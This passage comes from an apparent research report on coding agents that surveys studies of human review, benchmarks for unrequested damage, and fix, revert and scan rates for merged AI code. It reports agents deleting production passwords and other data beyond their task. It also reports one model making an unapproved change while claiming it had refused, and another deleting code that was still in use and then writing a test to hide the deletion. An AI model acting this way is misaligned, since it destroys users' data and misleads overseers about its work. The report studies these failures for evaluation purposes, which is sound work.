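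People may have read some of these pull requests without leaving a record, and the count also includes pull requests that never merged. Review was about as sparse for human pull requests. In projects with both kinds, Duma and colleagues found that people had visibly taken part in 30.1% of the agent pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones.

About 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. Counting comments therefore overstates how much people evaluate agent code.

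*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in the average project, 34.5% of agent pull requests and 30.5% of human ones merge with no human review. These figures are much lower than 84%, probably in part because each project counts equally in the average. Even so, only about a quarter of agent pull requests involve anyone other than the person who invoked the agent. In the rest, that person directs the agent and approves its work alone, as the participants in the Python experiment did.

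### Are reviewers becoming less careful?

Some evidence suggests that review is getting lighter. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that review comments per thousand lines have roughly halved since early 2024 across 2,135 repositories of AI developers. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent pull requests. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and they wrote fewer comments. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period.

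These trends could mean that working with agents makes reviewers complacent. Awan (2026) tested this in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, presented at the software engineering conference ESEM. The study compared 669 developers before and after their projects adopted agents, with a control group of 228 developers in projects without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Developers who worked with agents also tested slightly more, which counts against a general loss of care.

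The control group makes this stronger evidence about the cause than a before-and-after comparison, but it isn't conclusive, because unlabelled AI use in the control projects would hide part of any effect. The result doesn't directly contradict that of Yu and colleagues, who compared agent pull requests with human ones, not projects with and without agents. They acknowledge that agents may have improved during the study, in which case approving more of the agents' work would be reasonable. Not all measures indicate lighter review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

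None of these studies of real projects recorded which approved changes contained faults, so they can't show whether reviewers now miss more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company where AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, the load per reviewer doubled, and much of the reviewing moved to automated tools. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change didn't rise, which is indirect evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But like any count of fixes, this measure includes only problems that somebody noticed, so it would also have stayed flat if faults had doubled and the fraction noticed had halved.

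## How much unrequested damage do coding agents do when every change is checked?

Most of the evidence so far depended on somebody noticing a problem. To avoid relying on that, researchers can run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that they can inspect and then discard. They record the sandbox's contents before and after the agent runs, and a program lists the differences. Any difference that the task didn't call for is a possible side effect, even if no user would have spotted it.

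### Comparing the state before and after

In the shop example, the comparison would list two changed files: the customer list, which has the new entries the owner wanted, and the sign-up file, which she didn't want emptied. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, make this comparison by computing a short fingerprint of every file before and after the run, so even a one-character change shows up. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, uses a program to match and compare the rows in two complete copies of a database, ignoring columns such as timestamps that change on every run.

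Checking every change still requires deciding which differences count as damage. Khurdi lists the changes that each task allows and examines everything else. According to *SWE-Shift* (2026), an earlier test called AppWorld does the same. The alternative is to write a test for one harm, such as an empty sign-up file. A list of allowed changes can catch damage that nobody predicted, but it raises false alarms about any harmless leftovers it doesn't cover. A test for one harm raises fewer false alarms but doesn't check anything else the agent did.

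Neither approach catches damage that leaves no trace in the final state. If an agent makes a private file public for a minute and then private again, the two snapshots are identical. Reading a password doesn't change any file either. Qu and colleagues therefore also log the agent's commands and the files it reads.

### Building a test for harmful success

Chen and colleagues built VERIHARM-BENCH from tests for particular harms. They started with 200 existing tasks that each ask for a short script and come with a test of whether the script works. For each task they used the following procedure:

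1. An agent does the original task, and another model, the proposer, reads a record of what the agent did.
2. The proposer changes the instructions slightly, either by leaving out a detail or by giving the agent more freedom to decide. The new wording has to sound like an ordinary request and must not ask for the harm.
3. The proposer also writes a harm test, a small program that passes only if one particular kind of damage is present.
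4. The agent does the altered task without seeing the harm test or the final task test. Both tests then run on the state it leaves behind.
5. If the agent completed the task and did the damage, the altered task becomes a candidate. Otherwise the proposer sees what happened and tries again, up to five times in total.

The task that resembles the shop example began as a request for a script that appends one file to another. The proposer added that the script should not append the same content twice. The agent complied by emptying the second file, so the run passed the task test, triggered the harm test and counted as a harmful success.

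The researchers used four agents and two proposers to collect 1,046 candidate tasks. Two AI models scored each candidate on criteria such as whether the harm test was correct and whether the request sounded natural, and the 150 with the highest scores became the benchmark. As a check, human annotators accepted 21 of 25 tasks sampled from the benchmark, but only 2 of 25 sampled from the 150 lowest-scoring candidates.

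Chen and colleagues then tested four stronger agents that had played no part in building the benchmark. Each agent tried each task once.

| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it and did the harm | Completed it without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5-Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
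| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

Agents did the designated harm in 60.7% of all runs, and about 96% of those runs passed the task test. Runs without the harm passed about 94% of the time, so passing the test was almost no evidence of whether the agent had done damage. The benchmark's design partly explains this, because it included a task only if an agent had passed the task test while doing harm. About half of the 150 tasks involve deleting or overwriting data, and 23% involve loosening file permissions.

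### Why 58.2% is not an everyday rate

All 150 tasks are in the benchmark because an agent had already done harm on them, after a proposer searched for wording that would cause it. The rate of harm on these tasks would therefore overstate the rate in ordinary work. Even with wording designed to provoke harm, the proposers' first attempts produced a harmful success only 16% to 21% of the time.

The everyday rate depends on how many ordinary tasks resemble these 150, which the benchmark can't show. *ClashBench* (2026), which tests whether agents disrupt other running jobs to finish their own, has the same limitation. It explicitly warns that it is a stress test, not an estimate of how often incidents happen.

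Stronger agents repeated the original harms 58.2% of the time, which still suggests that the risky wording affects agents in general and not just the ones used to find it. If those harms had been flukes, new agents would seldom have repeated them.

Even for this kind of task, the figure could be too high or too low. The annotators rejected 4 of the 25 benchmark tasks they checked, so some of the recorded harms probably aren't real. Each harm test also detects only one kind of damage, so an agent that avoided it may have caused another kind.

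### How much the wording matters

Qu and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios with ordinary requests and tested four coding products with up to six models, in about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user asks the product to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four products deleted the passwords.

This benchmark included a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent set off fewer traps in it than a scripted reckless agent did. It didn't require a real agent to have already done harm in the scenario, so it selects less strongly for harm than VERIHARM-BENCH, although every scenario still contains a trap. Agents overstepped in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model.

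The product mattered at least as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source agent. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands checking with the user more often before continuing. The two products completed similar shares of tasks, about 70% and 75%, so OpenHands didn't get its low rate by doing less work. The researchers had switched off the prompts for approving each action. Users who keep those prompts on and read them might stop some of this damage.

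Qu and colleagues also tested whether telling an agent its limits reduces overstepping. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether they included a "Scope of consent" block stating what the agent was allowed to do. Removing the block raised the overstepping rate from 0.0% to 17.1% in Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on a benchmark that states the limits, yet overstep in about one task in six when they are unstated.

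The usual size of this effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the 17-point rise as an upper bound. In the main set of 500, where they also varied four other features, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 11.8% of scenarios that stated the limits and 14.4% of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results from the smaller set were also unstable across random seeds. Without the consent block, another model, MiniMax-M2.7, overstepped in 21.1% of scenarios under one seed and 6.6% under another.

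The wording of an instruction can make a large difference on some tasks, though its average effect may be small. A measured rate is therefore specific to the style of instruction tested. To apply it to everyday work, a researcher would have to know how often real users tell the agent what is off limits.

Automatic rules classified each run by whether the agent had overstepped, and some of those classifications were wrong. Human reviewers rechecked 50 runs and upheld 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged. The false alarms were concentrated in one category, where the snapshot taken after the run was empty, which was enough to trigger a rule for missing content. The published rates are therefore probably somewhat too high. The reviewers found no overstepping in the 25 runs that the rules had passed, but a sample that small can't exclude a miss rate of up to about 14%.

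### How many clean runs are enough?

Agents don't behave the same way every time, so one harmless run doesn't prove that an agent handles a task safely. Khurdi measured this variation with AgentRelBench, a set of 20 simulated office tasks in customer service and IT support. These are not coding tasks, but the agents can change a live database unsupervised, as coding agents can. In the main task, an agent has to wait because a board has not yet approved a change. Nine models did 2,128 runs in total. Most model-task pairs had 8 or 16 repeats and a few had 32, each from a fresh copy of the database.

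No model did damage on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 runs out of 16. Among the models used to develop the benchmark, 13 pairs of model and task had at least one damaging run, and on average 80% of a pair's runs did no damage. Among the models that Khurdi had kept aside until the end, the average was 57.5%, but only five pairs had a damaging run, fewer than the eight he had set in advance as the minimum for a reliable result.

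The chance of missing the damage follows from simple probability. If an agent does damage on a given run with probability p, the run is clean with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probability that two in a row are clean is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the probability that k runs are all clean is

(1 − p)^k

Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of its 32 runs on the main task, or about 16%. At that rate, a single run has a 27/32 (84%) chance of showing no damage, and four runs in a row have a slightly better than even chance of all being clean. A tester needs 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing any damage, because the probability that every run is clean is (27/32)^17 = 0.056 after 17 runs and (27/32)^18 = 0.047 after 18.

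| Chance of damage per run | One run misses it | Five runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 9 |
| 5/32 (about 16%) | 84% | 43% | 18 |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 299 |

The estimate of 18 runs is uncertain because it comes from a small sample (5 out of 32). The 95% interval for p is 5.3% to 32.8%, so the tester could need anywhere from 8 to about 55 runs.

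Khurdi's 80% probably understates the problem for rare damage, because it covers only pairs that did damage at least once in eight runs. A pair that does damage 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of doing any in eight runs, so most such pairs were left out.

One run per task is enough to estimate an average across many tasks, because lucky and unlucky runs balance out. The single runs in VERIHARM-BENCH therefore support its average of 58.2%, but identifying which tasks a particular agent will reliably handle without harm requires repeated runs of each task.

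Some agents may still fail the same way every time. Khurdi wrote the tasks so that damage would happen sometimes but not always. Only five pairs produced damage among the models he had kept aside. None of the five failed on every run, but that result is statistically compatible with up to 45% of such pairs doing so.

### When the agent or the task test reports that all is well

Llama 3.3 70B made the unapproved change in 12 of 16 runs while reporting that it had refused to. Anyone who judged those runs by the agent's messages would have recorded 12 safe refusals. The other models rarely did this, but these runs are a good reason to check the database instead of the agent's account of what happened.

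The simulation's own success checks did little better. On the main task, the models that Khurdi had set aside did damage in 20 runs, and the checks marked 18 of them as successful. The checks tested only whether an incident had been reopened and whether the change was still at the right stage. In the 18 runs, the agents had edited fields that the checks didn't cover, such as the description or the closing notes. The shop's tests had the same gap.

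An agent's own tests can hide damage too. In one example from *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark in which agents remove outdated code, the model Kimi deleted a part of the program that was still in use, then wrote a passing test that checked that the part was gone. All seven models in the study broke something that had worked, in 115 runs altogether. In 72 of those runs the agent also repaired something, so a visible improvement doesn't show that the rest of the program still works.

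### Damage to features that already worked

Real project histories give a less selective picture than the benchmarks with traps, because nobody chose the tasks for the harm they might provoke. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) took 280 sequences of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked through each sequence on top of their own earlier code. After every request, hidden tests checked the new feature and all earlier ones.

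Depending on the model, the agent broke at least one previously passing test in 23% to 43% of attempts at a sequence of 20 requests. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate. If each request had the same independent chance of breaking a test, these rates would correspond to about 1.3% to 2.8% per request. This conversion is rough because failures cluster. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code.

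The agents seldom repaired the damage, as only 14% to 33% of failing tests ever passed again. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished piece of code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Telling an agent that its work had failed a check helped it complete more sequences, but it also raised the share of sequences with a broken test by 3 to 9 percentage points, evidently because some of the repairs caused new damage.

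*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar benchmark, SWE-Maintain, built from 100 sequences of three tasks. Five coding systems, each running two models, did every later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own earlier changes. Of the 1,996 starting points that included agents' changes, 1,349 (68%) already failed tests from earlier tasks, and agents fully repaired only 1.9% of these.

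Most of the failures counted in the 68% are task failures rather than side effects, as this report uses those terms. Many of the tests failed because the agent had never solved the earlier task, and in 28% of the failing cases it hadn't produced a valid change at all.

The runs that started from the developers' code give a cleaner measure, because that code passed every earlier test at the start. Agents solved the new task in about 45.6% of these runs, but solved it and kept all the earlier tests passing in only 33.6%. So in 12% of runs, or about a quarter of the successful ones, they did what was asked but broke something that had worked.

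This 12% per task is several times higher than Cuadron and Gupta's 1.3% to 2.8% per request. The models probably explain part of the gap, since Pan and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while Cuadron and Gupta included the strongest models of late 2026. The instructions were also much shorter in SWE-Maintain, with a median of 24 words, compared with an average of about 600 words per request in Cuadron and Gupta's study. An agent with a 24-word instruction has to guess more about what to preserve. Real users may well write instructions closer to 24 words than to 600.

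### What passing tests leave out

Code can pass every test and still contain a fault that only later work exposes. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted the bodies of functions in existing projects and had agents write new ones. They kept the versions that passed the original tests, then had each agent do the same follow-on task with its own version and with the human version. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the agent did worse with agent-written code, by as much as 13.1 percentage points. In the other four, it did equally well or better.

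Common measures of code complexity didn't explain the difference. A better predictor was whether the agent had quietly changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version carries on with an empty one. No test covers that situation, so the change is a silent fault until another part of the program relies on the error. Patel and colleagues could trace only about a fifth of the failures they examined to such changes, and don't know what caused most of the rest.

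Later studies found a smaller problem. In SWE-Maintain, once all earlier tests passed, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' code (2.7 points better on their own, 95% interval −0.5 to 6.1). Cuadron and Gupta found differences of at most 4 points for every model they compared. The newer models may write sounder code than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 generation that Patel and colleagues tested. The projects in SWE-Maintain are also small, with a median of about 1,700 lines, so they have fewer hidden dependencies to break.

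All three studies can detect damage only if it affects a later task. They would miss the loss of the sign-up dates, for example, unless a later task called for a feature that uses those dates. Tests drawn from project history can therefore miss damage that a full comparison of files and databases would catch, although the tasks are more realistic.

### From test rates to field rates

A field rate is the rate in everyday use. To calculate one, a researcher needs to divide real work into types and know three things about each: its share of all tasks (s), how often agents do harm on it (h), and the probability that somebody notices the harm by the stated date (d). The rate of undetected harm per task is then

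U = the sum over all types of s × h × (1 − d)

Benchmarks measure only h, but the overall harm rate can also depend heavily on the share of tasks that are risky. Suppose agents do harm on 58% of risky tasks and 1% of all others. The overall harm rate is then 2.1% if 2% of everyday tasks are risky, and 6.7% if 10% are. Nobody has measured the share of coding requests that resemble the tasks in VERIHARM-BENCH.

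These benchmarks also don't measure the probability that a user would notice the harm, because no user takes part in the tests. They count all the harm, including what a user would have seen at once. The formula needs a separate value of d for each type of work, because a single average would be misleading here, as it was with the planted faults.

One way to get the right mix of tasks is to rerun real requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT conversations. They took a random sample of conversations with an existing model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted several kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the new model was released, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations and compared the results.

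The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in the tools available to the model. The approach does reduce a problem with artificial tests, which is that models sometimes recognise them and behave differently.

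That difficulty would be greater for coding agents, and the main study excluded traffic from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A conversation is only text, but rerunning a coding request requires a copy of the project as it was at the time, including its databases, permissions and connected services. It also has to include files unrelated to the request, because those are the ones a side effect can damage. If the shop's sign-up file is missing from the copy, the agent can't empty it, and the run will look safe.

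To estimate how often coding agents cause unrequested damage in real use, researchers would need to test them on a random sample of real coding requests, keeping the users' own words and approval settings. They would compare the complete state before and after each run, and people would judge the unexpected differences. Rare but serious harms would require many requests or repeats, since damage that happens once in a thousand runs takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Researchers would then have to check the resulting forecast against a random audit of changes that real teams had merged.

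## What do later fixes and scans reveal about merged AI code?

Software projects record every change they merge, so researchers can see what later happened to agent-written code in real use. Many look for follow-up fixes, which are changes that repair a problem that an earlier merged change introduced. Others run static analysis on the code before and after a change and count the new warnings.

Much of this work uses AIDev (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents (Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened in 116,211 GitHub projects. An earlier paper about the dataset, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), describes a comparison group of 6,628 human pull requests from popular projects. AIDev's data ends at the beginning of August 2025, so studies that use it describe much weaker agents than those of late 2026.

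### Linking a change to its repair

One approach is to trace a bug back from its fix. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) explains the standard method, the SZZ algorithm, which finds the earlier commits that last edited the lines a fix deleted. Some deleted lines have nothing to do with the bug, so SZZ sometimes identifies the wrong commit. It also can't trace a fix that only adds lines, because there are no deleted lines to look up. For example, if the shop's script left the customer list readable by everyone, the fix might be a single new line that restricts access.

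*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones in popular Python projects, tracing bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. The agent pull requests introduced bugs about as often as the human ones or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

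Takerngsaksiri and colleagues worked forwards from the merge instead. For each merged pull request, they searched for a later one that met four conditions:

1. It merged in the same project within the next 30 days.
2. AIDev labels it as a fix.
3. It edits at least one of the same files.
4. At least one shared file is more than boilerplate, such as a change log that nearly every pull request touches.

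Of the 4,505 merged agent pull requests that were followed for the full 30 days, 22.9% had a candidate fix. But a busy file can receive several fixes in a month, most of them for unrelated problems, so this figure is far too high to be a fault rate.

### How 22.9% became 4.1%

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore checked whether each candidate fix repaired the earlier change. Two of them independently read 50 pairs of pull requests and agreed on 45. They then had the language model Claude Opus 4.8 classify the remaining pairs. Only 203 of the 4,505 merges, or 4.5%, had a verified fix.

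To measure the judge's errors, one of the researchers labelled 100 new pairs. The judge had called 60 of these fixes, and the researcher agreed on 54, so 90% of its positive verdicts were right. Of the 203 merges, 14 had a fix verified by people and 189 had one identified only by the judge. Keeping 90% of the 189 leaves 170, and adding the 14 gives 184, or 4.1% of all merges. The uncertainty in the judge's precision gives a range of 3.7% to 4.3%.

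This adjustment removes false fixes but doesn't add real ones that the method missed. The four conditions exclude a repair that edits a different file, arrives after 30 days or forms part of a pull request labelled as a new feature. The judge may also have rejected some real fixes. It found no fix among the candidates for 829 merges, and if it was wrong about 5% of those, another 41 merges would belong in the count, more than twice the number the adjustment removed.

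The 4.1% figure is therefore best read as a minimum for the share of agent merges with a fault that somebody fixed within 30 days. Some of those faults are failures to do the requested task, so the figure isn't a rate of harmful side effects.

Errors in linking fixes to merges don't seem to explain why agent merges needed more fixes than human ones. In the same projects and over the same period, the odds of a candidate fix were 1.41 times as high for agent merges, and the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high. The judge's precision was 90% for both groups, although each estimate comes from only 30 pairs.

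### Fixes and reverts rank the agents differently

A team can also undo a bad change completely, which is called a revert. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, also used AIDev to look for reverts in the 90 days after a merge. The table compares the results with the verified fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found.

| Agent | Verified fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
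| Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |

Codex had the highest fix rate but the lowest revert rate, so someone choosing an agent by fix rate would reach a different conclusion from someone using revert rate. Human pull requests had a revert rate of 11.5%. Codex's rate was much lower, Devin's was somewhat higher, and the other three agents' rates were about the same.

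Part of the disagreement may come from how Kraishan detected reverts. Kraishan searched the messages of later commits to a pull request's most-changed file for signs of a revert. A matching commit could have undone somebody else's change to the same file, and the search misses bad code that a developer rewrites without mentioning a revert. Teams also differ in whether they repair a faulty change or remove it. The Claude Code figures are weak in any case, since its fix rate comes from 63 pull requests.

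### Following single lines

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line that people and agents added to 182 active projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They recorded whether and when a later commit changed or deleted each line, and classified the purpose of that commit, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.

Many lines were still unchanged when the study ended, and some were only a few weeks old. Survival analysis accounts for this, as it does in medical trials where some patients are still alive at the end. A line that was 40 days old and unchanged when the study ended counts as having lasted at least 40 days, and it drops out of the calculation after that age. The result is a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly lines in two groups change at any given age. A ratio of 1 means the two groups change at the same rate.

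Lines written by agents did not change significantly faster than lines written by humans in the same projects (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% interval 0.85 to 1.45). But bug fixes and other corrections changed agent lines at a 49% higher rate (interval 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

These percentages don't measure how many lines were faulty. A bug fix often edits correct lines around the fault, which inflates the count. A fix that only adds lines changes no existing line, so both this count and SZZ miss the fault.

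### How much depends on the method

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) did a similar analysis of 648,959 lines from 215 AIDev projects and also found that agent lines did not change sooner than human lines. Agent lines changed more slowly when every pull request counted equally (hazard ratio 0.83), but the difference was not significant when every line counted equally.

An invented project with 100 pull requests illustrates the effect of weighting. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The rate of later change is 91% when counted by line and 1% when counted by pull request.

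In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same researchers (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) then varied nine choices of method, such as the unit of counting and how lines were tracked, to test how far such findings depend on them. For Devin, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects showed agent lines changing sooner when the calculation treated every line as independent. Only 3 did after it accounted for single commits often changing many lines of a project at once.

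Rahman and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the 49%. Xia and Miller classified commits mainly with rules about file types and message wording, and used a language model for unclear cases. Rahman and colleagues found that keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.38), while language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. For example, the keyword rules counted a commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style" as a bug fix, though it only changed formatting. After they corrected the language models' labels for known errors, about 24% of the commits that changed existing code were bug fixes, whether the code came from agents or people.

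This doesn't refute Xia and Miller's finding, because they measured how quickly corrections reach a line, while the 24% is a share of all later changes. They also checked their labels against one researcher's labels for 100 commits and found close agreement (kappa of 0.94). But nearly half of the later changes to agent-written lines came from agents. If agents are more likely than people to put "fix" in a commit message, agent code will appear to need more correction than it does. The higher rate of corrections is plausible but not well established.

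### Scanning the code before and after

Static analysis can flag possible faults even if nobody has noticed them or described a repair. Xia and Miller ran two scanners on the changed files before and after each commit. Semgrep scans for insecure patterns, and OSV-Scanner checks whether a project's outside packages have known vulnerabilities. Per line changed, agent commits introduced 1.14 times as many Semgrep warnings as human commits and 1.51 times as many serious warnings. For vulnerable packages, the ratios were 1.10 overall and 1.15 for serious cases.

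Kraishan found the opposite in the older AIDev data. Only 2.9% of agent pull requests contained a suspicious security pattern, compared with 4.6% of human ones, mainly because agents less often wrote passwords and similar secrets directly into the code. The rate varied widely among agents, from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose pull requests were also by far the largest. Per line of code, agents and people differed very little. The two studies covered different periods and looked for different things, since Kraishan used a short list of text patterns covering eight kinds of weakness. Neither result supports the claim that agent code generally triggers many more warnings than human code.

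*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit, but it doesn't compare AI-assisted code with human-written code. It scanned 302,579 commits that carried traces of an AI tool, from 6,299 projects. About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Of the 484,366 issues found, 89.3% were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Most code smells are too minor to count as harmful side effects. Likely errors, such as using a variable that doesn't exist, appeared in 0.5% of commits, and possible security problems in 1.7%.

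AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

Liu and colleagues then checked the latest version of each project and found that 22.7% of the introduced issues were still there. The share was almost the same, 22.8%, for issues more than nine months old. This suggests that projects remove many issues early and leave much of the rest alone, although the older issues come from different commits and tools than the newer ones.

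The true surviving share may be higher. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about one in six of those the program had marked as gone was still present. If the errors in this sample are typical, roughly a third of all issues survived. The same check found that 85.9% of the warnings were genuine. Because it covered only code that the scanners had flagged, the reported recall of 100% was guaranteed and doesn't show how many faults they missed.

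An issue's survival in the code is also a poor measure of whether anyone noticed it. Maintainers may know about an unused variable and not care. If somebody deletes a file for unrelated reasons, every issue in it counts as resolved, even if nobody knew about them.

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) scanned 1,210 merged bug-fix pull requests written by agents. About 16% introduced at least one new issue. Most of the 1,190 issues were again code smells. Only 48 were bugs, but the scanner put 41 of them in its most severe class. The most common bug was calling a function with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash the program when that line runs. This study has no comparison with human-written pull requests either.

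These scanners would flag a call with a missing argument but not the shop's script described earlier, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a change did no unrequested damage.

### Why a neglected project can look clean

Fix rates count only faults that somebody found, so they depend on both how many faults there are and how carefully people look. The table shows two invented projects that each merge 1,000 agent changes.

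| | Attentive project | Neglected project |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with a fault | 60 | 100 |
| Share found and fixed within 30 days | 50% | 10% |
| Fix rate | 3% | 1% |
| Faulty changes left | 30 | 90 |

The neglected project has more faults than the other project and three times as many left in its code, but its fix rate is only a third as high. Someone comparing the two fix rates would think the neglected project's agents were safer.

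The published fix rates come mostly from popular or active projects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used only projects with more than 500 GitHub stars, and Xia and Miller required at least ten commits a month. A small company's internal tool may have one maintainer and few users, so its fix rate could easily be lower than 4.1% even if its agents make more mistakes.

### What a 30-day window misses

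Some faults take longer than 30 days to find. Liu and colleagues describe a change to Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, in which Devin used a variable that did not exist. Any user who ran that code would have got an error, but the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. In another project, Devin added a web request with no time limit in December 2024, so the program could wait forever for a reply. That line was still in the code when Liu and colleagues checked the latest version.

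Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week. This pattern would appear if most faults surfaced quickly and few remained after a month, but also if people found the conspicuous faults quickly and hardly ever found the others.

Suppose 100 merged changes each contain one fault, and 40 of the faults are easy to notice while 60 are hard to notice. People find half of the remaining easy ones each week and 1% of the hard ones each month. After four weeks they have found about 38 faults, just over half of them in the first week. New fixes have almost stopped, yet 62 faults remain, nearly all of them hard to notice. A curve of fixes over time therefore can't show whether many faults remain or almost none.

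### When agents repair their own work

Of the verified fixes for agent merges, 69.6% were written by the agent that wrote the original change. People wrote 27.4%, and other agents or bots wrote the rest. Copilot wrote 95% of the fixes for its own merges, and Codex wrote 59% of the fixes for its own.

The agents may not have noticed their own mistakes. A user may have found the fault and told the agent to fix it, and the project's history often won't record that. Self-repairs also don't show how many faults the agents left unfixed.

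Some of these fixes may just be the next step of unfinished work. A developer who writes code by hand often tries it out and corrects it before opening a pull request. Someone using an agent might merge the first version, try it, and then ask for a correction. Only the agent user's correction would show up as a follow-up fix, even if both developers made the same mistake and corrected it on the same day. Part of the 1.62 ratio could come from this difference in habits.

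Other studies attribute more of the repair work to people. Xia and Miller found that people made more than half of the bug fixes to agent lines, and Rahman and colleagues found that people made most changes of any kind to agent code. Both studies used information attached to individual commits to identify who made each change. Codex usually commits under the developer's own name, so both studies probably counted some of its repairs as human work.

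### Do more fixes mean closer scrutiny?

As the first section explained, agent code could have a higher fix rate just because people examine it more carefully. For that alone to explain a ratio of about 1.6, people would have to find faults in agent code about 1.6 times as often as in human code.

The available evidence doesn't settle this. People visibly took part in about the same share of agent and human pull requests, as the section on human detection reported, but that concerns review before the merge. Within the same project, agent pull requests with ten times as many review comments and other review items had 2.4 times the odds of a verified fix. Closer attention could explain this, but so could difficult changes that attract more comments and also contain more faults. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that pull requests that took ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the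 odds of needing a fix, which fits the second explanation.

Xia and Miller compared projects by the share of pull requests they merged without review. For each additional 10 percentage points, agent lines changed about 6% faster relative to human lines. Reviewers may be catching problems before the merge that would otherwise be corrected later. But the result covers all later changes, not just fixes, and is barely statistically significant. The six project characteristics in the analysis, including review, together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

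Scanner comparisons avoid the problem of uneven scrutiny because they apply the same rules to everyone's code. They would be the best way to settle the question if their results agreed, but Xia and Miller's scans were less favourable to agents than Kraishan's.

Unlabelled AI use in the human group has a more predictable effect: it makes any real gap look smaller. After adjusting for the judge's errors, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found rates of 3.34% for agents and 2.10% for humans, a ratio of 1.59. If 12.3% of the human group was really agent work, the share Barrak and colleagues found in their own sample, and it needed fixes as often as labelled agent work, the true human rate would be 1.93% and the ratio would be 1.73.

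Human-written code mislabelled as agent code also narrows the gap. Rahman and colleagues checked 221 of the agent pull requests in their study and found that people had written all of the substantive code in 16.

Correcting the labels would improve the comparison between agents and people, but it wouldn't reveal undetected faults. To estimate how many there are, researchers have to inspect merged changes whether or not anyone has complained about or repaired them.

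## How often is AI-generated code insecure when it is tested directly?

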